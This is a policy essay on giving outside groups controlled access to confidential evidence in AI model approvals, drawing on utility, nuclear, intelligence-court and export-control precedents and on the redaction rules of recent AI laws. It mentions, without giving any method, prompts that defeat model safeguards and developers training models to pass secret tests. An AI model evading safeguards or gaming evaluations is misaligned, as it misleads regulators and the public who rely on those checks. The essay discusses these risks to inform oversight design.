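Suppose a developer's safety case includes four findings about a model's hacking ability. The model broke into 12% of the test networks, which the developer could publish without much risk. A new training method made the model refuse most requests for help with an attack, but the method is a trade secret. One prompt still gets past the refusals, and that prompt is security-sensitive. An intelligence agency believes that a foreign government is already using a similar prompt, but the agency's report is classified.

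Disclosing a developer's training method does harm if a competitor learns it. A patients' group doesn't build models, so it can usually read about the method after promising in writing not to pass it on. A prompt that exploits a weakness in the system would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and a promise gives little protection if someone hacks the reader's computer. The regulator therefore has to vet the readers and control where they read the prompt, though it can often publish it once the developer has fixed the weakness. Only people who have government clearance and need the information for their work may read a classified agency report, so most groups would have to rely on a cleared representative.

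American pesticide law lets the public see health and safety tests on registered pesticides, even though the data is valuable. Anyone who requests the data must affirm that they will not pass it to a multinational producer, and a rival that relies on the tests for its own application usually has to pay for them. The same approach could open much of an AI developer's test data to the public, but it would not protect a training method, because a rival could copy the method without telling a regulator.

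### Protective orders in utility cases

A protective order lets named people see confidential evidence on set conditions. In a typical utility case, the company files a complete version of its evidence and a public version with passages blacked out, and the judge approves the terms of the order. The outside group then names the lawyers and experts who need to see the complete version, and each signs a non-disclosure agreement. They can use what they learn to question witnesses and write their own evidence, which they must also file in complete and public versions. The judge clears the room when the hearing reaches confidential material.

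At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a group that has asked to intervene can request the complete version of a confidential document by sending the company a signed confidentiality agreement. The company must supply the document within five business days unless someone objects, in which case the commission decides. California law lets consumer groups that do not trade in energy see utilities' market-sensitive plans for buying power, under confidentiality rules. A group can usually also challenge a company's claim that a document is confidential, which the company must then defend.

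The main cost of these orders to a small group is lawyers' time. If the invented rural patients' association needed 20 extra hours to prepare two versions of its filings, it would pay $3,000 at its lawyer's rate of $150 an hour, a small part of its $220,000 budget. Finding an expert could be harder, because stricter orders exclude anyone who helps a competitor make business decisions, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for a rival developer or advise one.

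The group's own members can't see the evidence either. A lawyer who learns that a forecast depends on one doubtful contract can tell the judge but not the members or a journalist. If the group then settles the case, its members have to trust that the settlement was good.

### Sensitive documents in nuclear cases

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to deal with an earlier difficulty. A group must submit a specific, supported challenge before the commission will admit it to a hearing, but it may need confidential documents to write one. The commission therefore lets some groups see documents before it has admitted them. Its usual procedure, as set out in hearing notices from before the new rules of December 2026, works as follows:

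1. Within 10 days of the notice, the group explains how the decision could harm it and why the public version of a document is not enough.
2. Within 10 days of receiving the request, the staff decide whether the group is likely to qualify for a hearing and has a legitimate need for the document.
3. If the staff agree, the readers sign a non-disclosure agreement or accept a protective order.
4. The group has 25 days after getting access to submit challenges based on the document.

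A group can appeal quickly to a judge if the staff refuse access. Documents about a plant's physical security have stricter rules. Each reader must undergo fingerprinting and a background check and pay a few hundred dollars. The group must store the papers in a way that satisfies the commission's inspectors or read them at an approved site.

The first, second and fourth steps can take 45 days, longer than the 30-day review of an AI model. A regulator could shorten the process by vetting readers once a year, but it would still have to decide whether each reader needed a particular document. That decision can shut a group out entirely. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the commission's refusal to hold a closed hearing for San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that wanted to contest the analysis of a terrorist attack on spent fuel at California's Diablo Canyon plant.

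### Cleared lawyers and special advocates

Passing a background check is not enough to get access to classified evidence. In the United States, a government agency or contractor has to sponsor a person for a security clearance, and the process often takes months. Some lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay obtained clearances and read the classified evidence in a secure building near Washington.

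Britain created special advocates in 1997 for people appealing against deportation on national security grounds. The government appoints a security-cleared lawyer, who can talk freely with the person until reading the secret evidence. After that, the lawyer normally needs the court's permission to communicate with the person about the case. In the closed hearing, the lawyer can argue that the government should disclose more and can question the government's witnesses. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under restrictions must still be told enough about the allegations to answer them.

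The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance hears most cases without an opposing party. Since 2015 it has had to keep a list of at least five outsiders with security clearance. It appoints one when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judges find an appointment inappropriate. This arrangement is closer to what an AI review would need, because the outsider argues for the public's interest in privacy instead of representing one accused person.

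The public pays for these advocates, so they cost a small group little, but the group loses control of its argument. An advocate for the rural patients might read that the government's test network had full-time security staff and not realise that most small hospitals have none. Someone at the association would notice at once, but the advocate could not ask them after reading the evidence.

Developers have somewhat better protection. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government had to show Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court relied on the company's property rights, which an outside group in an AI review would usually lack.

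### Published thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods. A small group can read the thresholds for free and argue that they are too high or too low. But the Commerce Department keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied the thresholds properly.

Companies can also use public thresholds to design products that fall just below them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400, and the government rewrote the rule a year later. De Mooy warns of the same problem with computing thresholds for AI, because better algorithms and later training can make a model more capable without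 pushing it over the threshold. De Mooy would use a public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, then test those for dangerous abilities.

Another reason to keep the tests themselves secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. The developer could still know in advance what result would block a release.

### What AI laws let developers redact

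California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years, but it need not send that version to the state. Reports of safety incidents, and of risks from a developer's internal use of its models, are also exempt from California's public records law.

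New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state amended the act to match California's law and gave its financial regulator broad power to write rules. The regulator might therefore define what counts as a justified redaction. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

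The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual outside auditor who sees the unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may forbid copying or even note-taking. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the audit report with redactions, so a private firm hired by the developer may know more than the officials who enforce the law.

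The FRONTIER Act would give the federal regulator more information. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that redacts its safety framework or its report on a new model must send the regulator the full version. But the bill would also let developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that California's law lacks. This could cover the safeguards, which a safety group would most want to examine. A developer could also delay publishing its report on a model released under confidentiality agreements for security reasons, as long as it sent the regulator a copy.

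Redaction rules are stricter for reports by independent verification organisations, because officials can dispute a redaction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) says that a June draft of the federal legislation would have let developers limit verifiers' access, but that the July text omits this power.

| Document | Who can see the full version | Who can dispute a redaction |
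|---|---|---|
| California: safety frameworks and model reports | The developer | No specific procedure |
| Illinois: annual audit report (from 2028) | The auditor and the developer | No specific procedure |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: safety frameworks and model reports | The developer and the federal regulator | No specific procedure |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: verifiers' reports | The verifier, the developer, the federal regulator and the US Attorney General | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general; the regulator decides within 30 days |

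None of these laws lets an outside group read a redacted passage under a protective order. The July text does not let a group ask the regulator to review a redaction, although a group could try to persuade a state attorney general to ask. Congress could fix this by letting any admitted group dispute a redaction and by giving its vetted experts the same access as the verifier. The first change would add little burden, since the bill already requires a decision within 30 days. Developers would resist the second more, because they fear that each new reader adds to the risk of a leak.

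### Outside researchers' access and legal protection

Outsiders can learn about a model without reading any documents by testing it themselves. Many safety tests involve trying to get past a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of service often forbid, so a researcher risks losing an account or being sued. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. That policy might not cover a test of whether a model discriminates, and it does not stop a company from suing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks.

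*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed applying the methods of software security to AI. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, and developers would run reporting programmes and promise not to sue the researchers. A shared system would send each report to every developer it might affect, because one prompt can often defeat the safeguards of several companies' models. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for software, published a template for this promise that AI developers can adopt. It protects researchers only when they test the models of companies that have adopted it.

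The EU has gone further in two ways. Developers that signed the safety chapter of its code of practice agreed to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against those who follow responsible disclosure rules, but each developer sets criteria for choosing evaluators. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator checks their independence, funding and security, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that the request would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

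That procedure does not cover AI models as such, but an AI regulator could copy it almost unchanged. An official chooses the researcher instead of the company under study, and the company can raise only specific objections. The procedure's main weakness for this purpose is that applicants must belong to a research organisation, so a consumer group would need a university partner.

Voluntary disclosure has not made up for what is kept confidential. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers out of 100 on what they publish, reported that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The decline partly reflects new and stricter criteria, so disclosure may have fallen less than the scores did.

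### The computing and skill needed to check a result

A group with permission to test a model still has to pay for the tests. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which cost about $40,000. The rural patients' association wanted the same amount for computing, but most of the leaderboard's tasks were much simpler than breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

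Suppose each attempt to break into a copy of a small hospital's network costs $50, and the association can afford 800. If the model's true success rate is 0.3%, the association has a 9% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts against similar hospitals has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. The association could therefore run a careful test and still miss a serious danger. It would do better to check how many attempts the developer made and repeat only the tests that seem doubtful.

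Skill matters as much as money in testing a model. A specialist may get a model to complete an attack when a beginner could not, by giving it better tools or breaking the task into steps. The public version may also refuse the task, so a fair test of the underlying ability needs a version without the usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

Several proposals would provide publicly funded computing. SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could become part of the University of California. The plan is due by January 2027, but the project depends on funding from the legislature. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) proposed a public cloud called ILCompute. At the federal level, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes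 a June draft that would write into law the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that has given researchers computing time, data and training since 2024.

Outsiders could use public computers to study models whose weights anyone can download, but not models whose weights the developer keeps. To study those, a group needs credits for the developer's service or access to a secure facility where the regulator hosts the model. The June draft is a precedent for compulsory access, since it would make large developers give their models to people who maintain critical open-source software, so that the maintainers could find and repair flaws. Congress could require the same access for vetted groups in an approval process. It could also pay for staff at the public computing centres to run tests for groups, which would help with the shortage of skill.

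### What outsiders could argue in public

People can debate many of the disputed questions in an AI approval without seeing confidential evidence. They can argue about how much risk is acceptable before anyone tests a model. Hospital staff know who would suffer if an attack succeeded and how long they need to prepare. The public can also debate conditions of release, such as a delay, a limited first group of customers or a duty to warn hospitals, because these conditions affect them.

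If the regulator reported only whether a model had passed, the public could not tell how close it was to the limit. A range, such as a success rate between 10% and 20%, would let people debate the decision while giving an attacker almost nothing useful.

| Question | Who could argue it | What the regulator would publish |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable? | Anyone | The threshold and its reasons, before testing |
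| Who bears the risk? | Anyone | The kind of harm and the people exposed |
| Under what conditions should the developer release the model? | Anyone | The proposed conditions and the range of test results |
| Does the test resemble real life? | Anyone, with follow-up by cleared reviewers | A description of the test setting without its security flaws |
| Did the evaluators try hard enough? | Vetted or cleared reviewers | Hours spent, number of attempts and whether the safeguards were off |
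| Which prompts or flaws defeat the safeguards? | Vetted reviewers | Their number and severity; details after repair |
| What are foreign governments doing with similar models? | Government-cleared reviewers | An unclassified summary, where possible |

The fourth question is the hardest to assign because it requires both the rural patients' association's knowledge of small hospital networks and the evaluators' knowledge of what they tested. The regulator could publish a description of the test network early enough for the association to correct it before any cleared reviewer began work. If the closed review later raised another question about hospitals, the reviewers should be able to ask the association without revealing why.

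The public part should also come first because whoever controls clearances can exclude critics. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American courts have generally refused to second-guess the government's reasons for denying a clearance. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms with ties to political opponents, and federal judges ruled against four of those orders. An AI regulator could face similar pressure to keep out reviewers who favour slower development. An independent panel could choose the reviewers, but the government would still grant their clearances. Officials could therefore decide which critics can take part in any question the regulator leaves to the closed part of a review.
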